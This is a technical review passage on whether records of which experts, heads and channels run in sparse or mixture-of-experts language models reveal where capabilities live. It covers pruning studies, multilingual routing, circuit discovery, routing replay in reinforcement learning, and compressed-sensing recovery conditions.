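A common way to compare two supports is the Jaccard overlap, the number of parts in both divided by the number in at least one. If two unrelated prompts each use a random 50 of 100 heads, they share 25 heads on average and use 75 in total, so the overlap is about 0.33. Two random sets of 8 experts out of 128 share 0.5 experts on average and contain 15.5 in total, so their overlap is about 0.03.

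An overlap of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence that two lists of experts are similar, but no evidence of similarity between two lists that each cover half the model. Kiruluta's planned experiments would measure the overlap between the supports of different prompts, meaning the parts of the model that run for each prompt. Kiruluta estimates that 35% to 50% of the parts run, in which case the overlap expected by chance is between 0.21 and 0.33.

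These figures assume that all parts are equally likely to run. Suppose four of the eight places always go to the same four experts and the router fills the other four at random. The expected overlap then rises from 0.03 to about 0.35, even though the prompts have nothing in common. The overlap measured between prompts for unrelated tasks in the same model is therefore a better baseline than the formula.

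Combining the lists for all the tokens in a prompt destroys most of the information. If a router picks 8 of 128 experts at random for each token, the probability that a given expert runs at least once in 100 tokens is

1 − (1 − 8/128)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.998

The combined list would include nearly all 128 experts, whatever the prompt was about. Real routers use experts less evenly, so a few more might be missing, but counting how often each expert ran is still much more informative than noting whether it ran at all.

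Testing many experts at once also produces false discoveries. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. If none of them were involved in arithmetic, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still pick out about 307. About 15 of those would pass the same test on new prompts. An engineer can instead start with a much stricter threshold, such as 0.05/6,144, or about 0.000008.

Even that threshold can be misleading if the test counts each token as a separate observation. Neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts, so 10,000 tokens from 50 prompts contain much less evidence than 10,000 unrelated tokens. It is safer to calculate one frequency per prompt and compare those.

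A difference can also be real but too small to be useful. If an expert runs for 8% of coding tokens and 6% of other tokens, the difference will be statistically significant with enough text, but the expert running is only weak evidence that a token comes from code.

### Pruning a model for one task

Much of the evidence on localisation comes from engineers who want smaller models. They measure which parts a model uses for a task, delete the rest, and check whether the model can still do the task.

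Liang, Wang and colleagues, in *SEAP* (2026), did this with the channels and heads of Llama 2, a dense model. They sorted benchmarks into five categories: code, mathematics, common sense, reading, and factual knowledge. For each category they ran example questions through the model and scored every channel. One version of the score is

score = (variance of the channel's activation) × (length of its weight vector)²

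A channel scores highly if its activation changes a lot from prompt to prompt and its weights are large. The method adds up the scores within each head and removes the lowest-scoring channels and heads. This produces a separate mask, or list of parts to keep, for each category. A small classifier uses the start of the model's computation to select a mask.

With 20% of its parts removed, Llama-2-7B averaged 58.5% on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for the full model. With half removed, it averaged 47.0%. FLAP, an older pruning method, uses the same score to choose which parts to remove but calculates it from general text. The model pruned with FLAP averaged 52.8% with 20% removed and 35.3% with half removed.

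Only part of that advantage comes from fitting the mask to the task, because Liang and colleagues also changed how many parts they removed from each layer. When they gave FLAP the same allocation across layers, it averaged 54.5% with 20% removed and 38.9% with half removed. The remaining gaps of 4 and 8 points are a better estimate of what task-specific masks add. Some of this difference may reflect the form of the questions, since the examples used to build the masks came from the same benchmarks or similar ones.

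The results were worse when the model had to write out its answers. With 20% of the parts removed, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.1% to 8.9%, and the success rate on short programming tasks fell from 23.2% to 16.6%. FLAP scored below 2% on both. Choosing parts by task clearly helps, but the removed parts still contributed to performance on these tasks.

The most relevant result for localisation comes from a transfer test in which Liang and colleagues built a mask from each of 14 datasets and tried it on the other tasks. Masks from the same category generally reduced performance less than masks from other categories, and some worked as well as a mask built from the target dataset itself. So the masks reflected the type of task as well as the particular questions. But a mask that keeps 80% of a model does not narrow a capability down to a small set of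 parts.

### Experts that run often and experts that matter

Deleting whole experts gives a sharper test of activity records, because engineers can choose which experts to delete by counting how often each one ran. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with one that scores each expert by its contribution. The score is the router's weight times the length of the expert's output vector, averaged over only the tokens for which that expert ran.

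Removing the experts that run least often and removing those with the smallest average contribution when they run can give opposite orders. Suppose expert A runs for 20% of tokens with a contribution of size 1 each time, while expert B runs for 1% of tokens with a contribution of size 10. The first rule removes B first, but the second removes A first.

Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts in every layer without further training. The table gives average accuracy on two coding benchmarks, and accuracy on a set of eight multiple-choice tests.

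| Model and task | Full model | Least-used experts removed | Smallest contributors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, coding | 63.6% | 1.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, multiple choice | 75.0% | 50.6% | 69.2% |
| Kimi-K2, coding | 63.1% | 5.6% | 62.4% |
| Kimi-K2, multiple choice | 78.0% | 43.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding | 55.8% | 45.2% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiple choice | 72.1% | 48.3% | 50.3% |

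In the two largest models, keeping only the most frequently used experts destroyed the ability to write code, while keeping the same number of well-chosen experts preserved almost all of it. Qwen3-Coder's score on one of the two coding benchmarks fell from 84.1% to 0.7%. The smaller model shows the same pattern more mildly. This is strong evidence against using activity counts alone to decide which experts an ability depends on.

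The finding is compatible with Engmann and colleagues' result that neither an expert's frequency nor its average output size predicted the effect of removing it. They removed only one expert at a time. A score that is nearly useless for a single expert can still help choose thousands of them, because small average differences add up.

The choice of sample text mattered as much as the choice of score. When Lasby and colleagues scored the experts on general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, and some of the pruned models could not produce coherent output. This result comes closer than the other pruning results to locating an ability, because it shows that the experts that matter for ordinary prose are a poor guide to those that matter for code.

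After half its experts were removed using code samples to guide the choice, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept its coding ability but fell to 50.3% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 34%. Using general text to guide the choice improved the multiple-choice results only slightly, so most of that loss came from removing half the experts, whichever sample text was used. The loss is therefore weak evidence that the deleted experts held general knowledge.

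### What survival after pruning leaves open

Even if a pruned model can still write code, the deleted parts may have helped with coding in the full model. Suppose experts A and B can both match opening and closing brackets, and the full model uses both. Removing B does little harm because A can still match them, so an engineer might conclude that B has nothing to do with brackets. An engineer who removed A first might conclude the same about A. Two pruned models could both keep an ability while sharing very few parts.

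Deleting an expert also changes which other experts run. The router replaces it with the next expert on its list, and according to Lasby and colleagues, the difference between the two experts' outputs accounts for most of the error. Good performance after a deletion may therefore mean that the substitute's output was similar. To find out what the model loses without a replacement, an engineer would have to set the expert's output to zero and stop the router from choosing another.

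The parts that survive pruning may also serve other abilities. A model that writes code also has to read instructions, follow grammar and keep track of names, so the parts that coding needs include many that every task needs. To show that some of the 3,072 experts left in the pruned Qwen3-30B-A3B are specific to coding, an engineer would have to remove those experts and find that coding failed while other abilities survived. Pruning studies rarely try this, because their purpose is to keep the ability.

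### Experts for languages

Languages are a good subject for localisation because translations are almost perfectly matched prompts. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues ran the same passages in English and 12 other languages through four models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. They averaged the router's weights over each passage and measured how far each average differed from the English one.

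The differences in routing from English were large in the first and last layers and small in the middle. The middle layers therefore seem to use the same experts to process much of a passage's meaning in any language the model handles well. In Bambara, which the models handle very poorly, routing differed from English in every layer. Across languages, the models' reading comprehension tended to be better where middle-layer routing was closer to English. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95 in OLMoE and between 0.40 and 0.60 in gpt-oss-20b.

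To find individual experts, Bandarkar and colleagues used the kind of comparison described above. For each expert, they calculated

Δ = (share of tokens for which it ran on the special text) − (share on general English text)

An expert that runs for 40% of mathematics tokens and 5% of general ones has a Δ of 0.35. Δ was near zero for most experts and clearly different from zero for a few. An expert counted as multilingual if its Δ exceeded a threshold for any of the languages, and as a mathematics or medicine expert if its Δ exceeded the threshold for English text on that subject. With the threshold at 0.3 or higher, no expert in any of the four models was both multilingual and a mathematics or medicine expert.

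The lack of overlap between multilingual and subject experts is weaker evidence that models separate language from subject knowledge than Bandarkar and colleagues claim, because small sets often share no members by chance. For the mathematics test, they selected 22 of the 3,584 experts in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. If 100 of these experts were multilingual, a random choice of 22 would include none of them more than half the time. They found no overlap in four models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

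The removal tests are more informative. Blocking the multilingual experts in every layer did substantial damage, and so did blocking them in just the early and late layers, but blocking many of those in the middle layers did little harm. For the subject experts, blocking caused a large drop in performance in the middle layers and little harm in the early and late ones. Random changes to the router usually hurt performance too, so damage alone proves little. But the damage depended on the layer in the way the routing differences had suggested, which supports the explanation.

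They also tried making the subject experts run more often. They used English text to identify the mathematics experts, then raised those experts' router scores while the model solved problems in ten other languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, average accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.0%, an average of about four more correct answers out of 250 per language. In gpt-oss-20b, forcing nine experts to run for every token raised average accuracy from 68.9% to 71.5%, with the largest gain in Swahili, from 52.4% to 62.0%.

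These gains are small, and they may be smaller still on new problems because the researchers tuned the threshold and the strength of the change separately for each model. Extending the change slightly beyond the chosen layers turned the gain into a loss. Still, counts from English prompts identified experts that improved answers in other languages, one of the few cases in which an activity record led to a correct prediction about different prompts.

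*Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) largely confirmed the pattern across layers using lists of the experts that ran. It then used these lists to train only the experts selected for a language, leaving the router unchanged.

### Small circuits in ordinary dense models

The most precise localisation comes from a model that skips no computation. Arora and colleagues searched for the channels behind subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. That model uses all 458,752 channels for every token, so a record of which channels ran would include all of them.

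The experiment used pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". Multiplying the difference in a channel's activation between the two openings by a gradient gave an estimate of that channel's effect on the model's preference for the right verb. The highest-scoring channels on 300 pairs were then tested on 40 new ones.

Two scores measure the result. Let m be the model's preference for the right verb, measured as a difference between logits. The first score, called faithfulness, is

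(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

The second, called completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. Suppose the preference is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the completeness score is 0.05. Lower completeness scores are better, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

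With about 200 channels, both scores were close to perfect. The second score measures what happens when the chosen channels are missing, which pruning studies usually don't test. Neither score measures damage to other abilities, so the channels may have other uses.

Circuits built from channel activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from entries of the feed-forward layer's output vector. An engineer who recorded only the output entries could conclude that an ability was spread across the model even though a few hundred channels accounted for it.

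The researchers also examined the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method found 257 important channels. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but the wrong one.

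Across 50 similar questions, adjusting just one channel in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. This is much stronger evidence than finding the channel in a list, although Arora and colleagues admit that full circuits still contain too many channels for a person to interpret easily.

Localisation therefore doesn't require sparse inference. It requires an estimate of each part's effect and a test on new prompts.

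### Replaying recorded choices to fix a fault

Activity records have one clear practical success in debugging, and it comes from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often run the same weights in two programs, a fast one to write the answers and another to calculate the weight updates. The calculation assumes that both programs give each token about the same probability.

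Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, found that a mixture-of-experts model can send the same token to different experts in training and inference. The training and inference programs round numbers slightly differently. If the router picks the eight highest-scoring experts, and the eighth and ninth have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which of the two the token passes through.

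Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 2,048 mathematics problems, and the experts chosen by each program for the same text were recorded. About 10% of the routers' choices differed between programs, and 94% of tokens had a different set of experts in at least one layer. If each of the 48 layers had differed independently 10% of the time, over 99% of tokens would have been affected, so the differences were somewhat concentrated in particular tokens.

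Their remedy, called rollout routing replay, saves the list of experts that ran while the model was writing and makes the training program use the same list. The training program still calculates the weights of those experts from its own router scores:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the training program's score for expert i, and the sum covers only the experts on the saved list. Keeping the scores in the calculation lets training keep adjusting the router.

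Replay also tests whether the routing differences caused the mismatch. Before replay, the KL divergence between the two programs' predictions was 0.00154, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. Replay reduced it to 0.00075, removing nearly nine-tenths of the excess over the dense model. This is a rough estimate because the dense model is a different size, but it suggests that routing differences caused most of the extra mismatch.

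Replay sometimes improved training substantially. In one experiment with a standard training algorithm, the model without replay reached an average of 62.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, then collapsed after 60 steps. With replay, it reached 71.8% and remained stable for all 180 steps. On software engineering problems, replay raised the best score from 31.8% to 38.6% and prevented a collapse at around step 90. It made training about 3% slower.

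Other corrections for the mismatch also help. In another experiment by Ma and colleagues, a method that adjusts the importance of each token prevented the collapse without replay and reached 69.2%, compared with 70.7% for replay alone.

Developers have since reported mixed benefits. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that, of the changes specific to mixture-of-experts models, replay is the most important for stable reinforcement learning. *Relax* (2026) found that replay reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38% in two training systems, but rewards rose the same way with and without it. *Miles v0.1* (2026) says replay may help little when text generation and training run at the same time, because the two programs then differ for many other reasons.

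Replaying a list of experts doesn't replay the whole computation. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that the vectors entering each layer, the router's scores and the experts' weights can all still differ. Replay can also introduce error, because the updated router may no longer choose the saved experts. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting bias in the gradients. The saved list also has to be complete and correctly aligned with the tokens (*T1*, 2026), which takes extra work in long tasks where a model alternates between writing and using tools.

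The engineers found this fault without knowing what any expert does. They had two lists of experts for the same token in the same model, and the lists should have matched, so every difference pointed to a problem. An engineer investigating a wrong answer usually has no list of the experts that should have run. The list from a similar prompt with a correct answer can serve as a substitute, but some differences will then come from the prompts themselves.

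Replay could still help with such an investigation. If a prompt produces a right answer on one run and a wrong one on another, an engineer could make the second run use the first run's experts and see whether the answer changes. That would test whether the routing caused the error, which comparing the two runs' lists of experts can't do.

### Records that change with the batch

The same prompt can produce different lists even within a single program. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, the result is 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

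Ma and colleagues, citing work from Thinking Machines Lab, explain that on a server with many users, the number of requests processed together (the batch size) keeps changing because requests arrive and finish at different times. The software may use a different calculation routine for a different batch size, and that routine may add the same numbers in another order. In a dense model, this usually changes the activations slightly. In a mixture-of-experts model, it can change which expert runs, which can then affect the routers in later layers.

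Other people's requests can change which experts the router selects for a user's own tokens. This differs from the problem with Deja Vu, which runs parts for one user because another user's text needs them. Thresholds and top-k rules for channels have a similar weakness to the router's, since a value near the cutoff can fall on either side of it. However, a channel near the cutoff usually contributes much less than a whole expert.

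An engineer who reruns a failed prompt to see which experts were involved may get a different list, and perhaps a different answer. Saving the list when the failure happens avoids this. To judge whether two prompts' lists differ meaningfully, the engineer can first run one prompt several times in batches of different sizes and see how much its list changes.

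## Do recovered supports tell more than learned gates?

A router and a sparse-recovery solver each produce an explicit list of parts, and the software then runs those parts, so both lists are equally accurate records of what ran. Kiruluta distinguishes the lists by where they come from. A recovered support is an estimate of which parts the full model would have used, and theorems give conditions under which that estimate is correct. A mixture-of-experts router's list is not an estimate of this kind, because no fuller model exists. Kiruluta reports no experiments, so the case for recovered supports depends on whether the theorems apply to a language model and on results from related methods.

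### How opaque a learned gate is

Most routers score expert i by wᵢ · h, where h is the token's vector and wᵢ is that expert's learned weight vector. If expert 5 ran and expert 9 did not, then (w₅ − w₉) · h was positive.

Apart from a rescaling that affects both scores equally, h is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, so an engineer can split the difference between the scores exactly into one term per layer. If layer 3 contributed +2.0, layer 6 contributed −1.5 and everything else +0.1, expert 5 won by 0.6 and would have lost without layer 3's contribution.

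Interpreting those contributions is harder. Lasy and colleagues found that a router can select the same expert for many unrelated narrow topics. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* concludes that, without an explicit training objective, nobody should expect router scores to have "a metric system aligned with human standards". Solving for the support wouldn't remove this difficulty, because the support would still include heads and channels with several roles.

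Learned gates also have regularities that an analyst can study. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin (2026) took the part of the token's vector that each router reads and rotated it into a common set of coordinates. A single linear rule then explained 39% to 71% of the variance in how this part changed from one layer to the next. The rule had 79% to 90% of the predictive power of rules fitted separately to each layer.

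### What the solver takes from training

Kiruluta's method also has learned components. The dictionary Ψ comes from traces of the full model, so building it requires a criterion for what counts as "active", such as a cutoff on the size of each part's output. If that criterion is a poor guide to which parts matter, the dictionary will be too.

The proposal also includes a small prompt encoder that chooses the measurement matrix by task type. In one version, a low-compute controller picks candidate parts and the solver only refines the selection. This controller does much the same job as a learned gate. That is consistent with Kiruluta's wording, which contrasts recoverable supports with learned gates "alone".

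The solver's hardware and continuity penalties can also change the list for reasons unrelated to relevance. Consider a single part that the system can measure directly, with the continuity penalty Kiruluta suggests. The solver minimises

½(z − α)² + λ|α| + γ(α − α_prev)²

where z is the measurement, α is the estimate for this token and α_prev is the estimate for the previous one. Let λ be 0.1, γ be 0.5 and the cutoff be 0.2. If the part had a value of 1 for the previous token and the new measurement is 0, the solution is α = 0.45. The part runs again although the measurement shows no sign of it. If instead the part was off before and the new measurement is 0.4, the solution is 0.15 and the part doesn't run. Without the continuity penalty, the estimate would have been 0.3 and it would have run.

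Load balancing distorts a router's choices in a comparable way. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained models with 256 experts per layer and penalised any expert whose average routing probability exceeded 0.40%. An equal share is 0.39%, so the penalty pushes the router towards using all experts almost equally, whatever the text contains.

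The effect of the solver's continuity penalty is easier to isolate than the effect of the router's load balancing. An engineer who saved the measurements could set the penalty to zero, solve again and see which parts the penalty had added or dropped. Load balancing shapes the router's weights throughout training, so there is no separate term to remove afterwards.

### The recovery conditions

Write M for AΨ, the matrix that turns the unknown list α into measurements. It has m rows, one per measurement, and G columns, one per part. Suppose k parts are active. Kiruluta's main theorem requires the restricted isometry property, which says that for every list α with at most 2k nonzero entries,

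(1 − δ)‖α‖² ≤ ‖Mα‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖α‖²

for some sufficiently small δ. In words, M must roughly preserve the length of every sparse list. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain why the condition involves 2k entries when only k parts are active. Two different lists with k entries each can differ in up to 2k places. If M turned their difference into zero, both lists would give identical measurements and no solver could tell them apart.

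Under this condition, the error in the recovered list is at most

E = C₁η + C₂σ/√k

where η bounds the measurement noise, σ measures how far the true list is from having only k active parts, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. With no noise and exactly k active parts, the solver recovers the list perfectly.

A bound on the total error doesn't by itself guarantee the right set of parts, so Kiruluta adds a minimum-coefficient condition. Every active part must have a coefficient larger than E + τ, where E is the error bound and τ is the cutoff for running a part. The solver then misses no active part, but it can still include inactive ones. If E is 0.3 and τ is 0.1, an inactive part can get an estimate of 0.2 and run. To exclude such parts, the cutoff must be at least E, so the smallest active coefficient must exceed 2E. That requires a clear gap between active and inactive parts. In models with smooth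 activation functions, contributions vary gradually from large to small, so parts near the cutoff are likely to be misclassified.

Engineers can't practically check the restricted isometry property for a large matrix, because it covers an enormous number of possible lists. Kiruluta therefore gives a second condition that they can check. The coherence μ of M is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its columns. The true list is the only one with k or fewer entries that fits noiseless measurements if

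k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Both conditions depend on the dictionary Ψ as well as on the random matrix A. If parts 7 and 8 have the same column in Ψ, they have the same column in AΨ for every A, and no number of measurements will show which of them was active. Kiruluta claims in the theorem on the number of measurements that a random A is enough, but this also requires that Ψ map different sparse lists to different vectors.

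The theorems also cover a simpler problem than the one the system would solve. Kiruluta's error bound applies to the sparsest list that fits the measurements, but the system would add hardware and continuity penalties. Those penalties change the solution, so the bound no longer applies as stated.

### The conditions when a third of the model runs

Compressed sensing works best when very few entries are nonzero, but Kiruluta estimates that 35% to 50% of the parts run. In a model with 1,024 parts, the number of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 358 would be active at 35%.

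Kiruluta's theorem requires at least

m ≥ Cδ⁻²(k ln(eG/k) + further terms)

measurements, where C is an unspecified constant. The first term in the brackets is 358 × ln(e × 1,024/358) ≈ 734. Since δ is below 1, dividing by δ² increases the requirement. With C = 1 and δ = 0.5, it is about 2,940 measurements, nearly three times the number of parts.

The coherence condition is even harder to meet. With k = 358, μ must be below 1/715, so every pair of columns must be within about a twelfth of a degree of perpendicular. The Welch bound limits how close to perpendicular G columns can be in m dimensions:

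μ ≥ √((G − m) / (m(G − 1)))

Getting below 1/715 takes at least 1,022 measurements, only two fewer than the number of parts.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and recovery often works without them. David Donoho and Jared Tanner calculated how many measurements a standard solver needs to go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, for random matrices and noiseless measurements. This average-case threshold is a better guide to practice than a guarantee for every possible list. With 358 of 1,024 parts active, the threshold is about 717 measurements. Barin-Pacela and colleagues saw a similar transition in simulations, near m/G = 2ρ ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the active fraction. At 35% active, that rule gives about 752 measurements.

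| | 20 parts active | 358 active (35%) | 512 active (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k ln(eG/k), before constants | 99 | 734 | 867 |
| Coherence must be below | 1/39 | 1/715 | 1/1,023 |
| Fewest measurements that allow this coherence | 613 | 1,022 | 1,024 |
| Average-case threshold | 105 | 717 | 851 |

Computing 717 random mixtures of 1,024 features would take under a million multiplications, while a large language model uses billions per token. The difficulty is the quality of the features. Mixing them can't create information, so the system would need at least 717 independent, reliable clues about which parts will matter, all available before those parts run. With 1,024 such clues, it could solve ordinary linear equations without assuming sparsity. At this level of activity, compressed sensing reduces the number of measurements by only about 30%.

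One of Kiruluta's two ways to lower the requirement applies when the support changes slowly, because the solver then only needs to find the changes. With 20 changes per token, the main term is about 99 instead of 734. But this assumes that the previous support was nearly right, and errors can carry over from token to token.

The other way is to use the prompt or the hardware to narrow the choice. Kiruluta proposes compiling a library of efficient execution paths in advance and having the solver select among them. Picking one of 1,000 paths takes about 10 bits, whereas picking any 358 of 1,024 parts takes about 951. The smaller choice is much easier to get right, but the resulting record can distinguish only 1,000 situations per token. The solver would also be acting as a classifier, which a learned gate can do too.

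### What a correct list would mean

Even perfect recovery identifies the support only relative to the assumed dictionary. If the calibration counted every head with a large output as active, a perfect solver would list all those heads, including any that don't affect the answer.

Kiruluta accepts that formal guarantees may have little practical value if the sparse description doesn't capture the model's real dynamics. The calibration could also go out of date after further training. More subtly, the dictionary doesn't match the deployed system, because it describes a model that runs every part, while the deployed system skips many parts and so passes different vectors to its later layers.

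The solver has an advantage over scoring each part separately. Suppose there are two measurements, both equal to 1, and three parts, whose columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A gate that scores each part by how well it matches the measurements gives 1, 1 and 1.41, so with a cutoff of 0.9 all three would run. A sparse solver finds that the third part alone, with a coefficient of 1.41, reproduces both measurements, so it leaves the others out. If only the third part was active, the solver's list is correct and the gate's includes two inactive parts.

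The solver's objective is also written down, so an engineer can check how well a list fits the measurements and how much each penalty contributed. When confidence is low, the system can fall back on running more of the model. That protects the answer but makes the record harder to read, since a part may be on the list only because confidence was low. A log would have to mark the tokens where this happened. Kiruluta doesn't specify how to measure confidence, and a close fit isn't enough by itself, because several different lists can fit the same measurements.

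### Solvers and learned encoders in sparse autoencoders

Research on SAEs provides the closest comparison between solving for a sparse list and learning to predict one. An SAE's encoder usually multiplies the activations by a matrix and applies a simple function such as ReLU or top-k, much as a router does. Sparse coding, an older method, solves an optimisation problem for each input. The difference in quality between the two results is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder is trained once and then quickly approximates the solution for each input.

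O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this gap can't be zero for such simple encoders, even when compressed sensing could recover the right answer. Because the encoder computes scores for many features as linear combinations of fewer measurements, the scores can't vary independently, and a simple function applied to each score separately can't fully correct for that. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adds that the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and training finds the best solution.

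This is the best theoretical argument for Kiruluta's preference, since it shows that a linear gate can miss a support that a solver would find. It applies only where a true sparse support exists. The active parts of a dense model could form one, but a mixture-of-experts router has no hidden set of correct experts to recover.

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, greater accuracy on artificial data didn't lead to more readable features. In simulations with 16 features, eight measurements and three active features, sparse coding matched the true features more than 10% better than the other methods when all had to learn the dictionary. The researchers then used 406 million tokens of activations from GPT-2 small to train an ordinary SAE, an SAE with a two-layer encoder, and a sparse-coding method that took 100 optimisation steps per batch. GPT-4o described 500 random features from each method,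 and a second copy used the descriptions to predict where the features were active.

The median F1 was about 0.6 for both the ordinary SAE and the solver, and 0.83 for the two-layer encoder. With roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples, always answering "active" would score about 0.67, so the first two scores are little evidence that those features are readable. The solver's low score is weak evidence against solving in general, because O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained it poorly. But the most readable features came from the more complex learned encoder, so learning to predict a sparse list doesn't by itself make the result hard to read.

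Barin-Pacela and colleagues later asked whether SAE failures come from the encoder or the dictionary. They tested the methods on new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, the training data might pair concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, while the test pairs 1 with 3. A learned encoder can rely on the pairings in its training data, but a solver doesn't because it processes each input separately.

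With the true dictionary, the solver's lists gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With an SAE's dictionary, the solver did hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder. Learning a dictionary by sparse coding worked well with up to 500 concepts, where accuracy was 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. With 5,000 concepts, the learned columns pointed in largely wrong directions, and their average cosine similarity to the true columns was about 0.25.

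The method also works on real activations, though the gain is small. On eight text-classification tests with Gemma-2-2B, solving with a learned dictionary averaged 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for an SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. These tests didn't include new combinations of concepts, where the solver should help most.

The result is encouraging for Kiruluta's proposal in one respect. When an unusual prompt combines familiar operations in a new way, a solver with a good dictionary might list the right parts, while a learned gate would follow the patterns it learned in training. Engineers often want to understand faults on such prompts. The dictionary should also be easier to build than an SAE's, because engineers can observe the activity of heads and channels during calibration, whereas the concepts in an SAE are hidden. But a better solver won't correct the list if the dictionary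 is wrong.

### Routers designed for inspection

Another response to opaque gates is to make the gate itself more transparent. Ternovtsii and Bilak gave each expert an "anchor" vector aᵢ and scored it by cosine similarity with the token's vector:

rᵢ = τ(h · aᵢ) / (‖h‖‖aᵢ‖)

where τ here is a learned scale that controls how sharply the router favours the best matches. An engineer can see which anchors a token most resembles. In one sentence, "film" went almost entirely to an expert whose typical tokens included "film" and "movie", and "December" went mainly to one for the names of months. The main expert for "1995", however, had "Tri", "cost" and "red" among its top tokens. Its anchor shows that the match was close without explaining why.

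The cosine rule is more like an ordinary gate than it looks. For a given token, ‖h‖ and τ are the same for every expert, so the ranking depends only on h · (aᵢ/‖aᵢ‖), as it would in a linear router whose weight vectors all have length 1. Fixing the lengths stops an expert from ranking higher simply because its weights are large, but an engineer can also inspect the directions of the weight vectors in an ordinary router.

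Ternovtsii and Bilak compared cosine and linear routers in matched models with 256 experts per layer, training each model with three random seeds. Perplexity was 12.57 with cosine routing and 12.45 with linear routing. For one pair of these models, three language models rated how coherent each expert's typical tokens were. The cosine experts scored 0.12 to 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cosine routing did give each expert a somewhat narrower vocabulary. The researchers concluded that the training recipe, not the form of the router, mainly determined how well experts specialised.

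*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, a second paper by the pair, tested whether people could use the anchors to control a model. In its comparison with linear routing, pushing a token's routing towards the anchor of an expert for time words raised the probability of those words by 107%. In the linear model, raising the score of an expert for place names raised the probability of place names by 293%. Both routers therefore allow steering, but the figures don't show which allows more because they concern different categories of words.

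The paper argues that cosine routing makes specialisation easier to read, because an engineer can find an expert's role from its anchor instead of running test prompts. It didn't compare how accurately people or language models read the two kinds of router. Its labels for experts came mainly from the words that each expert's output promotes, and an engineer can inspect those outputs with either kind. The models had only 76 to 84 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

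These experiments weaken the premise that learned gates must be opaque. They show that changing the selection rule can make a choice easier to trace while leaving the experts' roles much the same, but they don't test recovered supports.

### Recovering the parts that matter

Compressed sensing has already helped researchers find important parts of a model, but they measured the effects of removing parts instead of using activity to predict what should run. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes how its researchers found the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off a random set of the 1,024 heads, measured the model's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems, and repeated this with 100 different sets. They then fitted

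y = β₀ + Φx + noise

where y holds the accuracies, β₀ is the accuracy with every head on, Φ records which heads were off in each run, and x holds the estimated effect of removing each head. A penalty on the size of x drove most of the effects to zero.

Removing the five heads whose loss was estimated to do the most harm made the model much worse at school mathematics but lowered its average on four general benchmarks by only 1.0 percentage point. Two of these heads accounted for most of the decline in mathematics. Earlier research had found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This is good evidence that the method found meaningful parts.

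The rest of the list was less reliable. The researchers compared it with the results of a search that removed every head individually, which took 1,024 evaluations. The compressed-sensing method found on average a third of that search's top five heads with 100 evaluations, and just over half with 300. The lower-ranked heads had small effects, so the two methods could easily rank them differently.

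This success depends on two features that Kiruluta's system lacks. The measurements come from interventions, so a large estimated effect is evidence of what the model needs. The list is also extremely sparse, with five important heads out of 1,024. Those five heads could not serve as a support by themselves, since the model performed poorly when the researchers kept only the mathematics heads and switched off most of the others. A support has to include everything the task needs, including the parts that all tasks share, which a list for locating an ability can leave out.

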